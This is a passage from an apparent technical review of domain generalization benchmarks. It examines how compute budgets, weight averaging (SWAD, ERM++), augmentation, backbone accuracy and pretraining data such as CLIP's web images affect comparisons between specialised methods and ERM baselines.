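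Even papers that keep the 20 trials differ in how they choose among them. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses 20 trials with oracle selection and two repetitions. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) uses 20 trials with training-domain validation and three repetitions, as in the original study, or 240 runs for a benchmark with four domains. ERM's average on the five datasets is 1.7 points higher with the oracle than without it, so copying a baseline from a paper that uses the other rule would create or hide a gap larger than most in the table. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) avoids this by running DomainBed's unmodified ERM under the same protocol as its own method.

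## Training length, cost per step and averaged models

Equal numbers of trials do not make compute equal if the cost per step differs. The total training compute is a product of five numbers:

$$C = M \times S \times B \times P \times c$$

$M$ is the number of models, $S$ the number of steps, $B$ the number of images per step and $P$ the number of passes per image. The last factor, $c$, is the compute needed for one pass, which runs an image forward through the network and then backward to calculate the gradient. Methods that use the same backbone have the same $c$.

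### What the same compute buys

By default, DomainBed trains ERM for 5,000 steps with 32 images from each training domain. With three training domains, that is 5,000 × 96 = 480,000 image passes. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) needs twice as many because it computes two gradients per step. After computing the first, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the second there, and uses that one for the update. The aim is to find weights where the loss is low and stays low throughout the surrounding region. The compute needed for a meta-learning method such as MLDG depends on the implementation. The table uses an assumed factor of three per step to account for the trial update and the second derivatives.

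| Training procedure | Cost per step, relative to ERM | Models | ERM steps for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| SAM | 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| MLDG (assumed cost) | 3 | 1 | 15,000 |
| Combination of 6 ERM runs | 1 | 6 | 30,000 |
| Combination of 60 ERM runs | 1 | 60 | 300,000 |

Measured times can differ from such counts. At the step times given earlier for D-GAP, the gradient-guided augmentation, 5,000 D-GAP steps take as long as 18,750 ERM steps.

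Extra training steps help ERM more on some datasets than on others. On PACS, 83 steps cover the training images once, so a run of 5,000 steps goes through them 60 times. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) found that ERM reached its best validation accuracy on PACS in fewer than six passes through the images, so more steps would be of little use. On DomainNet, 5,000 steps cover the training images less than twice. When Cha and colleagues trained ERM for 15,000 steps instead, its accuracy rose from 40.9% to 44.0%. None of the 13 other methods in the original DomainBed experiment exceeded 41.5% on this dataset.

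A method that uses three times as much compute per step as ERM would therefore have to lead ERM by about 3 points on DomainNet after 5,000 steps to match it at equal compute, but MLDG led by 0.3 points.

Cha and colleagues raised ERM's average over five datasets from 63.3% to 64.2%, probably mostly by training for longer on DomainNet. DomainNet accounts for 0.6 of those 0.9 points, and it is the only dataset on which they used more steps. They also changed the hyperparameter search, and in their appendix they attribute the gain to that change.

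### Why strong augmentation needs a longer schedule

A network trained with strong augmentation rarely gets exactly the same picture twice, and many of the pictures are harder to classify. It therefore needs more steps to fit them, but it can keep improving for longer before it starts to memorise individual images.

A simple model shows how this can reverse a comparison. Suppose accuracy starts at 40% and approaches a ceiling $A$ at a speed set by a time constant $\tau$:

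$$\text{accuracy}(t) = A - (A - 40)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

In a hypothetical example, accuracy has a ceiling of 80% and a time constant of 2,000 steps with weak augmentation, and a ceiling of 84% and a time constant of 5,000 steps with strong augmentation. After 5,000 steps, accuracy is 76.7% with weak augmentation and 67.8% with strong augmentation. After 15,000 steps, it is 80.0% and 81.8%, respectively. The curves cross just before step 12,000. A researcher who stopped at 5,000 steps would conclude that strong augmentation lowers accuracy by nine points.

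Short training may also explain why the wider range of TrivialAugment raised ERM's accuracy on PACS and OfficeHome but slightly lowered it on DomainNet, where a typical run covers the images only a few times. Testing this would require longer DomainNet runs with both ranges.

Christensen, Bench and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training length directly in *Ctrl-A*, but they tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, not on a new domain. They compared TrivialAugment with two versions of their own method, Ctrl-A, which adjusts the strength of each transformation during training. All three became more accurate when training increased from 200 to 350 epochs (passes through the training set), and improved slightly further by 500.

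They also tracked the loss on augmented training images divided by the loss on unaltered validation images. With both TrivialAugment and Cutout, this ratio ended near 2. The network still found the training images harder than new, unaltered ones, so it showed little sign of overfitting. Without Cutout, the ratio fell to about 0.75, which indicates slight overfitting. Researchers could use this ratio to check whether they stopped training an augmented baseline too early.

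The order of the methods also changed with the training protocol. Under the standard 200-epoch protocol, TrivialAugment reached 97.60% (± 0.07) and the two-operation version of Ctrl-A 97.53% (± 0.08), a difference within the uncertainty. Under a modified 500-epoch protocol, TrivialAugment reached 97.89% (± 0.18) and Ctrl-A 98.20% (± 0.09). Christensen and colleagues also removed Cutout, halved the learning rate and weight decay, and changed how they filled in the missing pixels of rotated images. Longer training may have contributed to the new order, but this experiment can't isolate its effect.

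Training every method for the same number of steps therefore favors some methods over others. A short schedule can make ERM with strong augmentation, or an invariance penalty that slows fitting, look worse than it would with longer training.

### Averaging the weights of one run

ERM can also use its compute better without more steps. During training, the weights keep moving because each step uses a different random batch. Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are the mean of all the weights so far. If averaging starts at step $t_0$ and $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, the average $\hat\theta_t$ after that point is

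$$\hat\theta_t = \frac{t-t_0}{t-t_0+1}\,\hat\theta_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\,\theta_t$$

If a weight takes the values 2, 4 and 3 in three successive steps, its running average is 2, then 3, then 3. The ordinary copy of the model trains as before, and the averaged copy makes the final predictions. Averaging takes some memory and a little arithmetic, but no additional gradient computations.

It is not obvious that averaging weights should give a good network, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, explain it by expanding the output $f$ around the averaged weights. The first-order terms cancel, because the deviations from a mean add up to zero. What remains is

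$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t) \approx f(\hat\theta) + \frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\theta_t-\hat\theta)^{\top} H\,(\theta_t-\hat\theta)$$

where $T$ is the number of networks in the average and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the last term is small, one network with averaged weights predicts almost the same as an ensemble, which runs all $T$ networks and averages their outputs. On 1,000 test-domain images from TerraIncognita, Arpit and colleagues found that this term was mostly close to zero.

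An ensemble helps because the expected loss of a single network equals the loss of the average prediction plus a term for how much individual networks vary around it. The variance penalty in augmented training comes from a similar split, but with variation across copies of an image instead of across networks. Averaging networks can remove only the variation between them, so if every network relies on the same misleading colour, their average does too. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) similarly links the variance to shifts in the kinds of images, and the remaining error, the bias, to shifts in correlations, such as the one in Colored MNIST.

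Cha and colleagues give a different explanation, based on the shape of the loss. Ordinary training tends to end at the edge of a wide region of weights with low loss, while averaged weights lie nearer its centre. If the loss surface shifts slightly in a new domain, weights near the centre are more likely to stay in the low-loss region. Cha and colleagues prove a bound on the new domain's loss that includes the worst loss within a given distance of the weights. On PACS, they also found that the loss rises more slowly around averaged weights than around weights trained with ERM or SAM. But SAM also seeks flat regions and gained much less accuracy, so flatness is probably not the whole explanation.

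SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) uses the validation loss to decide when to average a model's weights. Averaging starts when the loss has not improved for three checks, includes the weights from every step after that, and stops when the loss has stayed 20% or 30% above its starting level for six checks. The table shows results for a ResNet-50, averaged over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. Cha and colleagues took the two results marked "DomainBed" from the original experiment.

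| Method | Without SWAD | With SWAD |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, DomainBed | 63.3% | |
| ERM, rerun with longer DomainNet training | 64.2% | 66.9% |
| CORAL, DomainBed | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| SAM | 64.5% | 65.5% |

SWAD's reported gain of 3.6 points over ERM is measured against an ERM baseline with shorter training on DomainNet. With equal steps, the gain is 2.7 points. SWAD also uses somewhat more compute for validation. If a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a full training pass, SWAD's validation checks add about 5% to the training compute on PACS and about 40% on DomainNet, where the validation set is large. ERM with half as many checks would add half as much.

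On average, SAM scored 0.3 points higher than the rerun ERM while using twice the compute per step. It was about 2 points better on VLCS and OfficeHome but 4.5 points worse on TerraIncognita.

CORAL led DomainBed's ERM by 1.2 points, but by only 0.4 points once both used SWAD. Averaging the weights therefore removed most of the advantage of aligning features, even though the averaging itself uses no domain labels. The smaller lead is easier to detect because results with SWAD vary so little between repetitions. It is more than four standard errors, if the datasets' errors are independent. However, the repetitions used fixed hyperparameters, so these errors leave out the variation that repeating the hyperparameter search would add.

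Arpit and colleagues dropped SWAD's rules for when to start and stop averaging, and averaged the weights from step 100 to the end of training. This raised the accuracy of a single ERM run from 64.0% to 66.5% on the same five datasets, with no new hyperparameters to tune. The gain depends on which steps the average covers. Starting early worked better in their tests on PACS and TerraIncognita, and Cha and colleagues gained only 0.2 points on PACS from an average that mostly covered the last hundred or so steps.

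Averaging also makes it easier to choose when to stop training. For one TerraIncognita test location, the rank correlation between validation accuracy and test accuracy during a run was 0.21 for the ordinary network and 0.90 for the averaged one. Averaging raised this correlation for most test domains, but lowered it from 0.09 to −0.38 for PACS photos. Choosing between separate runs was unreliable with or without averaging.

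Averaging also improves accuracy on familiar domains. When training and test images came from the same mixture of OfficeHome domains, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 83.6%, a gain of 6.5 points, compared with 4.0 points on unseen OfficeHome domains.

### Combining several runs

Researchers can also combine models from separate runs. Arpit and colleagues trained six ERM models for each test domain, with different random seeds and hyperparameters, and compared four ways of using them. An "ensemble of averages" combines the predictions of six networks, each with already averaged weights.

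| Predictor | Training runs | Networks used at test time | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ERM network | 1 | 1 | 64.0% |
| One network with averaged weights | 1 | 1 | 66.5% |
| Ensemble of six ordinary networks | 6 | 6 | 66.8% |
| Ensemble of averages | 6 | 6 | 68.0% |

The abstract compares 68.0% with 64.0%, a 4-point lead that took six times the training. The lead over an ordinary ensemble of the same six runs is 1.2 points. Averaging the weights of a single run achieved most of the ordinary ensemble's gain with a sixth of the training.

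A single ERM run six times as long would also be a fair comparison. On TerraIncognita, the researchers trained for up to twice the usual 5,000 steps. Without averaging, test accuracy rose and fell with training length and was hard to predict from validation accuracy, so longer training alone may be a poor use of the extra compute.

DiWA, the method in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, averages the weights of independently trained models into a single network, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. This works well only if the models share a starting point, because averaging the weights of very different solutions can produce a useless network. According to Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, DiWA reaches 68.0% but averages 20 to 60 models. Its 3.8-point lead over ERM, which reaches 64.2%, is therefore a comparison of dozens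 of runs with one. DiWA needs several times as many runs as the ensemble of averages to reach the same accuracy, but only one network at test time.

All the runs in DiWA can use the ordinary ERM loss, so DiWA is more a way to use a larger compute budget for ERM than an alternative to it. The same is true of SWAD and the ensemble of averages. A paper that adds an invariance penalty and also averages weights should use ERM with the same averaging as its baseline.

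### ERM++

Teterwak and colleagues combined averaging with several other inexpensive changes into a new baseline, ERM++. It leaves the four hyperparameters that DomainBed searches for ERM at their default values and changes choices that DomainBed keeps fixed:

- Training length: the network trains until its validation performance stops improving, then continues with a tenth of the learning rate. This happens twice, and training ends at the third plateau. The limit is four times the usual one, or 20,000 steps on most datasets and 60,000 on DomainNet.
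- Full data: after finding the right length, the researchers train again for that long and include the validation images.
- Starting weights: the ResNet-50 comes from pretraining with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of an image.
- Weight averaging: the average begins early and runs to the end.
- Warm start: the new last layer first trains alone for 500 steps, so that its large early gradients don't damage the pretrained features.
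- Batch normalization: the layers that rescale features use statistics from the current batch instead of frozen ones, which adds noise and so acts as regularization.

They measured each change both by removing it from the full recipe and by adding the changes to ERM one after another. The table gives the effect on average accuracy over the five datasets.

| Change | Loss when removed | Gain when added in turn |
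|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Full data | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Warm start | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Training length | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Starting weights | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Batch normalization | 0.6 | already present at the start |

The additions raise ERM from 63.7% to 68.9%, and weight averaging accounts for almost half of the gain. Some of the individual numbers are doubtful. In the run without weight averaging, the accuracy listed for PACS is 72.3%, which doesn't fit the reported average of 65.9%, while 82.3% would fit exactly. Adding the new rule for training length left the scores on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet exactly the same, which would be surprising if all the networks had trained for a different number of steps. The effect of longer training is therefore the least certain result in the table, although Cha and colleagues' DomainNet runs support it.

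ERM++ has higher accuracy than several methods that use more compute. The compute figures below come from Teterwak and colleagues and include the runs needed to choose settings. MIRO adds a penalty that keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, and its result here also uses SWAD.

| Method | Runs | Relative training compute | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM++ with the usual step limit | 2 | 1 | 68.4% |
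| ERM++ | 2 | under 4 | 68.9% |
| MIRO with SWAD | 4 | 2 | 68.1% |
| DiWA | 60 | 15 | 68.0% |

Whether ordinary ERM had the same budget as ERM++ depends on which runs are counted. ERM++ trains twice, each time for up to four times as many steps as standard ERM, and also runs each batch through the averaged network. If a forward pass again takes a third of the compute of a full training step, ERM++ uses up to 2 × 4 × 4/3, or about 11, times the compute of one standard ERM run. This is still less than tuning ERM with a 20-trial search, which takes 20 runs. But the ERM++ total excludes the experiments used to develop its recipe. In those experiments, the researchers compared four sets of ResNet-50 starting weights by their accuracy on the test domains, a mild form of oracle selection.

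The comparison with specialised methods also depends on the starting weights. With the usual weights, ERM++ reaches 67.6%, slightly less than DiWA and MIRO with SWAD. Teterwak and colleagues describe this as matching earlier work, which is reasonable for differences of about half a point. There is good evidence that ERM++ is a strong baseline that needs little compute, but its lead over the best specialised methods may come entirely from a better pretrained network.

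Specialised methods can still improve a strong baseline. MIRO added 1.7 points of accuracy to ERM, 1.2 to ERM with SWAD, and 0.5 to ERM++. With ERM++, it raised accuracy by about 2 points each on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita but lowered it by 1 point on PACS. A simplified DiWA, which averaged three ERM++ runs, added 0.4 points but required three times the training.

### Do specialised methods add nothing?

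Sivaprasad, Goindani and colleagues (2021), in *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks*, claim that specialised methods add no value to an optimally trained ERM. Their main comparison cannot support this because ERM uses a larger backbone, Inception-ResNet, while the other methods keep their original backbones. ERM's 2.6-point lead over CORAL therefore includes the effect of a better network.

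In a fairer test in the appendix, the researchers reran ten specialised methods on the Inception-ResNet, using PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and the two digit datasets. ERM averaged 82.7%, DANN 81.8%, CORAL 81.3% and IRM 72.4%. ERM was best on all five datasets, but it led the runner-up by less than 0.2 points on PACS, VLCS and Colored MNIST. Every method trained for 30 epochs, so those that needed more compute per step than ERM also used more in total, and they still did not beat it.

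The remaining doubt is whether the settings favored ERM. On PACS, Sivaprasad and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered far more than most OOD methods do. ERM reached 89.0% with stochastic gradient descent and 77.7% with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Augmentation added 2.5 points. They chose the optimizer and its learning rate by studying ERM, then used the same training strategy for the other methods. They do not describe a separate search for each method, and the rerun has no error bars.

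Their ERM also probably wasn't optimally trained in general. With a ResNet-50, their best recipe averages 80.3% on PACS, while DomainBed's ERM reaches 85.5% with the same architecture and Adam. They also selected these models with the oracle, which should have raised their result. The rerun is good evidence that ten methods gave no benefit under one training recipe, but some might still help with their own settings, as CORAL and MIRO did on top of weight averaging.

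### Compute after training

Some methods also need compute when the model is in use. Test-time adaptation adjusts a network with unlabelled test images as they arrive, and most evaluations let each method take as long as it needs. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, instead send images at a constant rate. A method that takes three times as long as the interval between batches can adapt to only one batch in three. Under this rule, SHOT, a simple method from 2020, outperforms SAR, a more sophisticated 2023 method that was state of the art in ordinary evaluations.

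*Tempora* (2026) runs a time-dependent test of nine adaptation methods on ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photos with artificial noise, blur and other damage. On its hardware, a ResNet-50 takes about 38.7 milliseconds to classify 64 images without adapting, and the test bases its timing on 39.9 milliseconds per batch. That leaves 1.2 milliseconds for adaptation, which is too short for the backward pass that six of the nine methods need. At the same speed, running six networks one after another would take about 232 milliseconds per batch, while a single network with averaged weights takes about 38.7.

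## Pretraining and the pull of general accuracy

The training budgets in the previous section leave out most of the compute behind each result. A DomainBed run processes about 480,000 images, but its ResNet-50 has already been pretrained on ImageNet, with many passes through 1.28 million images. CLIP models need far more pretraining. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) trained fairly small ones for 32 passes through as many as 57 million images. At the upper end, that is 1.8 billion images processed, counting repeats, or about the same number as in 3,800 DomainBed runs. ERM and the methods compared with it normally share the same pretraining, but it affects how much any of them can still improve.

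### What augmentation adds to a pretrained network

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ERM with two backbones, each with and without DomainBed's standard augmentation. The last column is recalculated from their results.

| Backbone and training images | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 75.8% | 79.6% | 61.0% | 35.0% | 35.8% | 57.4% |
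| ResNet-18, augmented | 75.8% | 79.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-50, unaltered | 78.6% | 83.2% | 67.7% | 41.5% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 77.5% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 46.1% | 40.9% | 63.3% |

The reported average gains are 3.7 points from the larger backbone and 0.5 from augmentation. These averages fit the data only if they include the two datasets of digits, on which DomainBed uses neither a ResNet nor augmentation. Without those two datasets, the backbone adds about 5 points and augmentation about 0.7.

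Augmentation has a small average effect, but larger positive and negative effects on some datasets. With the ResNet-50, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points on TerraIncognita and 2.3 on PACS, but lowered it by 1.1 on VLCS, 1.2 on OfficeHome and 0.5 on DomainNet. The TerraIncognita gain is only 1.5 standard errors, but the ResNet-18 shows a similar gain of 5.0 points, or 3.5 standard errors. The PACS gain does not appear with the ResNet-18.

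Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that both ResNets had been pretrained with augmentation, so the networks already had some of its benefits before the experiment began. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a network pretrained without augmentation. It also fits the style-transfer experiment on PACS, where ERM gained 5.8 points, because ordinary ImageNet pretraining includes crops and flips but not style transfer.

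The ablation suggests that augmentation does not always close gaps between methods. CORAL leads augmented ERM by 2.2 points on OfficeHome and 1.3 on VLCS, but the same CORAL results lead ERM trained on unaltered images by only 1.0 and 0.2 points. The standard augmentation therefore weakened the baseline on both datasets and may have made CORAL look better. We can't be sure, because CORAL was not run without augmentation and might have improved as well. Augmentation is most likely to close a gap when it teaches the network to ignore something that changes in the test domain and that pretraining has not already taught it to ignore.

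### Ordinary accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

The backbone made a much larger difference than augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, OOD accuracy depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy. Two backbones are too few to establish this, but larger collections of models show a similar pattern.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on several new test sets. One was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected by following the original test set's procedure as closely as they could. All models did worse on ImageNetV2, but among the 78 models with no special robustness training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 1.00). On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, $R^2$ was 0.95.

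*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers. $R^2$ was 0.98 on FMoW satellite images and 0.88 for pretrained models on iWildCam. Changing the hyperparameters, the number of training steps or the amount of training data moved CIFAR-10 models along the same line when they were tested on a newly collected version of that dataset.

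The relation is straightest when both accuracies are stretched near 0% and 100%, where a point is harder to gain. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, as before, the line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) \approx s\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ord}}) + t$$

where $A_{\text{ord}}$ is accuracy on held-out images from the training distribution, and the slope $s$ and offset $t$ are fitted to ordinary models. Solving for $A_{\text{OOD}}$ gives the predicted OOD accuracy, $\beta(A_{\text{ord}}) = \Phi\big(s\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ord}}) + t\big)$. Taori and colleagues use a very similar scale and define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as its distance above this prediction:

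$$\mathrm{ER}(f) = A_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{ord}}(f)\big)$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however high its OOD accuracy. A method's gap over ERM therefore has two parts:

$$\text{gap} = \Big[\beta\big(A_{\text{ord}}(\text{method})\big) - \beta\big(A_{\text{ord}}(\text{ERM})\big)\Big] + \Big[\mathrm{ER}(\text{method}) - \mathrm{ER}(\text{ERM})\Big]$$

The first bracket is the advantage of being a better classifier in general, and the second is the advantage specific to the shift. Suppose the line has a slope of 0.7 and no offset. ERM reaches 90% on familiar data, so the line predicts 81.5% on the new domain. A paper's method, trained with more compute, reaches 92% on familiar data and has an effective robustness of 0.5 points. The line predicts 83.7%, so the method scores 84.2% and the paper reports a gap of 2.7 points. If ERM had the same compute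 and also reached 92%, the gap would be 0.5 points.

More compute, a better backbone or a generic augmentation can all raise ordinary accuracy. On shifts where OOD accuracy rises linearly with ordinary accuracy, they raise OOD accuracy too, whatever the training algorithm. In DomainBed, the larger backbone adds about 5 points, compared with 1.3 for CORAL. Comparing a method with a baseline copied from a paper that used a weaker backbone can therefore create a gap several times the size of the method's own effect.

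A better shared backbone can also shrink the accuracy gap between a method and ERM even if the method's advantage on the probit scale stays the same. An advantage of 0.1 on that scale equals 3.6 percentage points when ERM's OOD accuracy is 65%, but only about 1 point when it is 95%.

### Augmentation along the line and above it

Taori and colleagues tested a collection of models that includes ResNet-50s trained with Cutout, Mixup, AugMix, CutMix and DeepAugment. CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and DeepAugment alters images by passing them through image-to-image networks with randomly perturbed weights.

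| ResNet-50 training | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | −0.8 points |
| Cutout | 77.1% | −0.7 |
| Mixup | 77.5% | −0.5 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | −0.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | −1.1 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | +0.7 |

Cutout, Mixup, AugMix and CutMix raised ordinary accuracy by 0.9 to 2.5 points but barely changed effective robustness. Other ordinarily trained ResNet-50s on the list have effective robustness between −0.6 and +0.3, so even DeepAugment's result is not far outside the usual variation. These models come from different laboratories with different training recipes, so this comparison is weaker than one that changes only the augmentation.

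The results were different on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. A model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there, but almost none on ImageNetV2, where the style of the images does not change. This matches Gao and colleagues' finding on targeted augmentations that a transformation resembling the shift can lift a model well above the line, while a generic one mostly moves it along the line.

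None of the 204 models was trained with a domain generalization algorithm such as CORAL or IRM, so the collection can't show whether those methods fall on the line. The line also doesn't explain every small difference in DomainBed. In the comparison of stronger augmentations by Aminbeidokhti and colleagues and in the 100-trial search on PACS, the best OOD accuracy did not coincide with the best accuracy on the training domains. The fitted lines span models from very weak to very strong, but among ResNet-50s that score within a few points of one another, the scatter around the line can be larger than the differences the line predicts.

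### Why the line exists and when it breaks

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Images of the two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, are points in $d$ dimensions scattered around $y\mu$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, and its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. In the new domain, the class centre becomes $a\mu + b\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes $c\sigma$. Substituting these into the accuracy formula gives

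$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ord}}) + \frac{b\,(\theta\cdot\Delta)}{c\,\sigma}$$

The first term is a line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on how well the classifier's weights line up with the shift. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is close to zero. With $d$ = 100,000, a typical value of $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is 0.003. A classifier can be far above the line only if its training included information about the direction of the shift. Domain labels, a well-chosen augmentation, or pretraining data that resemble the test domain could supply this information.

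The two-feature example and Colored MNIST break the model's main assumption, that the shift is random, because their shift reverses a feature that ERM relies on. Ignoring that feature raises test accuracy and lowers accuracy on the training distribution. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that, for linear classifiers, noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to cause large OOD errors. They also find that the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy can turn negative under these conditions.

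The correlation also fails on some real data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on Camelyon17 tissue slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Strong augmentation greatly reduced this spread but did not remove it. General accuracy therefore can't explain the large gains from augmentation on Camelyon17 reported earlier, and a method has more room to make a difference there than on FMoW.

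Pretraining sometimes raises out-of-distribution accuracy only as much as the gain in in-distribution accuracy predicts, and sometimes more. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining improved both accuracies on FMoW but left the models on the same line as those trained from scratch. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line. They suggest one possible reason is that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with new camera angles but not with satellite images, all taken from above.

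### ImageNet as a hidden training domain

If pretraining data resemble the test domain, a benchmark may measure what the network learned in pretraining instead of what it learned from the training domains. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues call this problem leakage of test information. They tested for it by comparing fine-tuning, which updates the whole network, with linear probing, which trains only the last layer and leaves the pretrained features unchanged.

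With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labels, linear probing reached 67.9% on OfficeHome and fine-tuning reached 65.5%. In the DomainBed experiment, only CORAL, Mixup and SagNet scored above 67.9% on OfficeHome. On PACS, linear probing matched fine-tuning on photos (97.7% and 97.4%) but was far behind on sketches (45.9% and 77.1%). Photos were the PACS domain with the smallest measured distance from ImageNet and sketches the one with the largest, and linear probing did worse relative to fine-tuning as the distance grew.

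Leakage is only one explanation for these results. Yu and colleagues mention another possibility, that fine-tuning can damage good pretrained features. If that happened here, a gentler form of fine-tuning might have caught up on OfficeHome. Under either explanation, a method could gain accuracy on photo-like domains just by changing the pretrained network less.

They recommend starting from self-supervised weights, which are learned from unlabeled images, and reran ten algorithms with two such networks, MoCo-v2 (a ResNet-50) and MoCo-v3 (a vision transformer). The table shows each method's average lead over ERM across PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and NICO++ (photos with backgrounds such as grass or water). Fishr is another invariance method.

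| Method | ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | Transformer, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (accuracy) | 69.6% | 65.7% | 71.8% |
| SWAD | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| SagNet | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Mixup | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| GroupDRO | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| IRM | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| MMD | −3.8 | +0.2 | −4.8 |

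RSC rose from seventh place to second with both self-supervised networks, while Fishr and SagNet fell below ERM or level with it. Yu and colleagues read this as a sign that the usual protocol ranks methods unfairly. But ranks exaggerate small differences, and with the transformer, every method except SWAD and MMD is within 0.6 points of ERM, and RSC's second place is a lead of 0.2 points.

The runs also differed in more than their starting weights. The first column mostly contains older published scores, from 20 trials per method and 5,000 steps on DomainNet. The new runs used 10 trials, 15,000 steps on DomainNet and, on the two largest datasets, two test domains at once. IRM's deficit on DomainNet shrank from 7.0 points to 0.2 with MoCo-v2. This change accounts for most of IRM's improvement in the average, and longer training could have caused it. MMD recovered on DomainNet too, but the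 researchers had also lowered the range of its penalty weight.

To support their choice of weights, they compared each ranking with one from networks trained from scratch. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the usual weights, 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3. With only ten algorithms, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so this support is weak. SWAD, which averages the weights of one run, came first with all three networks and in training from scratch, and this result is more dependable.

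Yu and colleagues also recommend testing each trained model on several domains, because tuning for all of them at once is harder. In one DomainNet experiment, oracle selection raised accuracy by 0.82 points when it chose settings for one test domain at a time, and by 0.53 points when it chose one setting for three domains.

### Sketches and paintings in web-scale data

ImageNet contains few drawings, so sketches are still a new domain for a network pretrained on it, but not for CLIP, whose training images come from all over the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clipart, and applied it to LAION-200M, a web collection of 200 million images without near-duplicates. At least 7.9% of the images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet by the same strict count.

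They then trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 57 million images each, with and without renditions. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

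Leaving renditions out of the training data cut accuracy on most rendition test sets to about 0.4 times that of a model trained on a random web sample, but had little effect on accuracy on natural images. The model trained only on natural images also had much lower effective robustness on renditions. CLIP's apparent ability to generalize to drawings therefore came largely from having trained on drawings. The experiment used a small network and far fewer images than the largest CLIP models, but the accuracy ratio stayed similar from 4 million to 57 million training images, so there is no sign that scale alone would close the gap.

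If the backbone is CLIP, a PACS experiment that holds out sketches no longer tests an unseen domain, and it leaves methods little room to improve accuracy. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that an openly available CLIP model classified PACS with 97.0% accuracy before any training on it. A model fine-tuned on images from all four domains, including the test domain, reached 97.2%.

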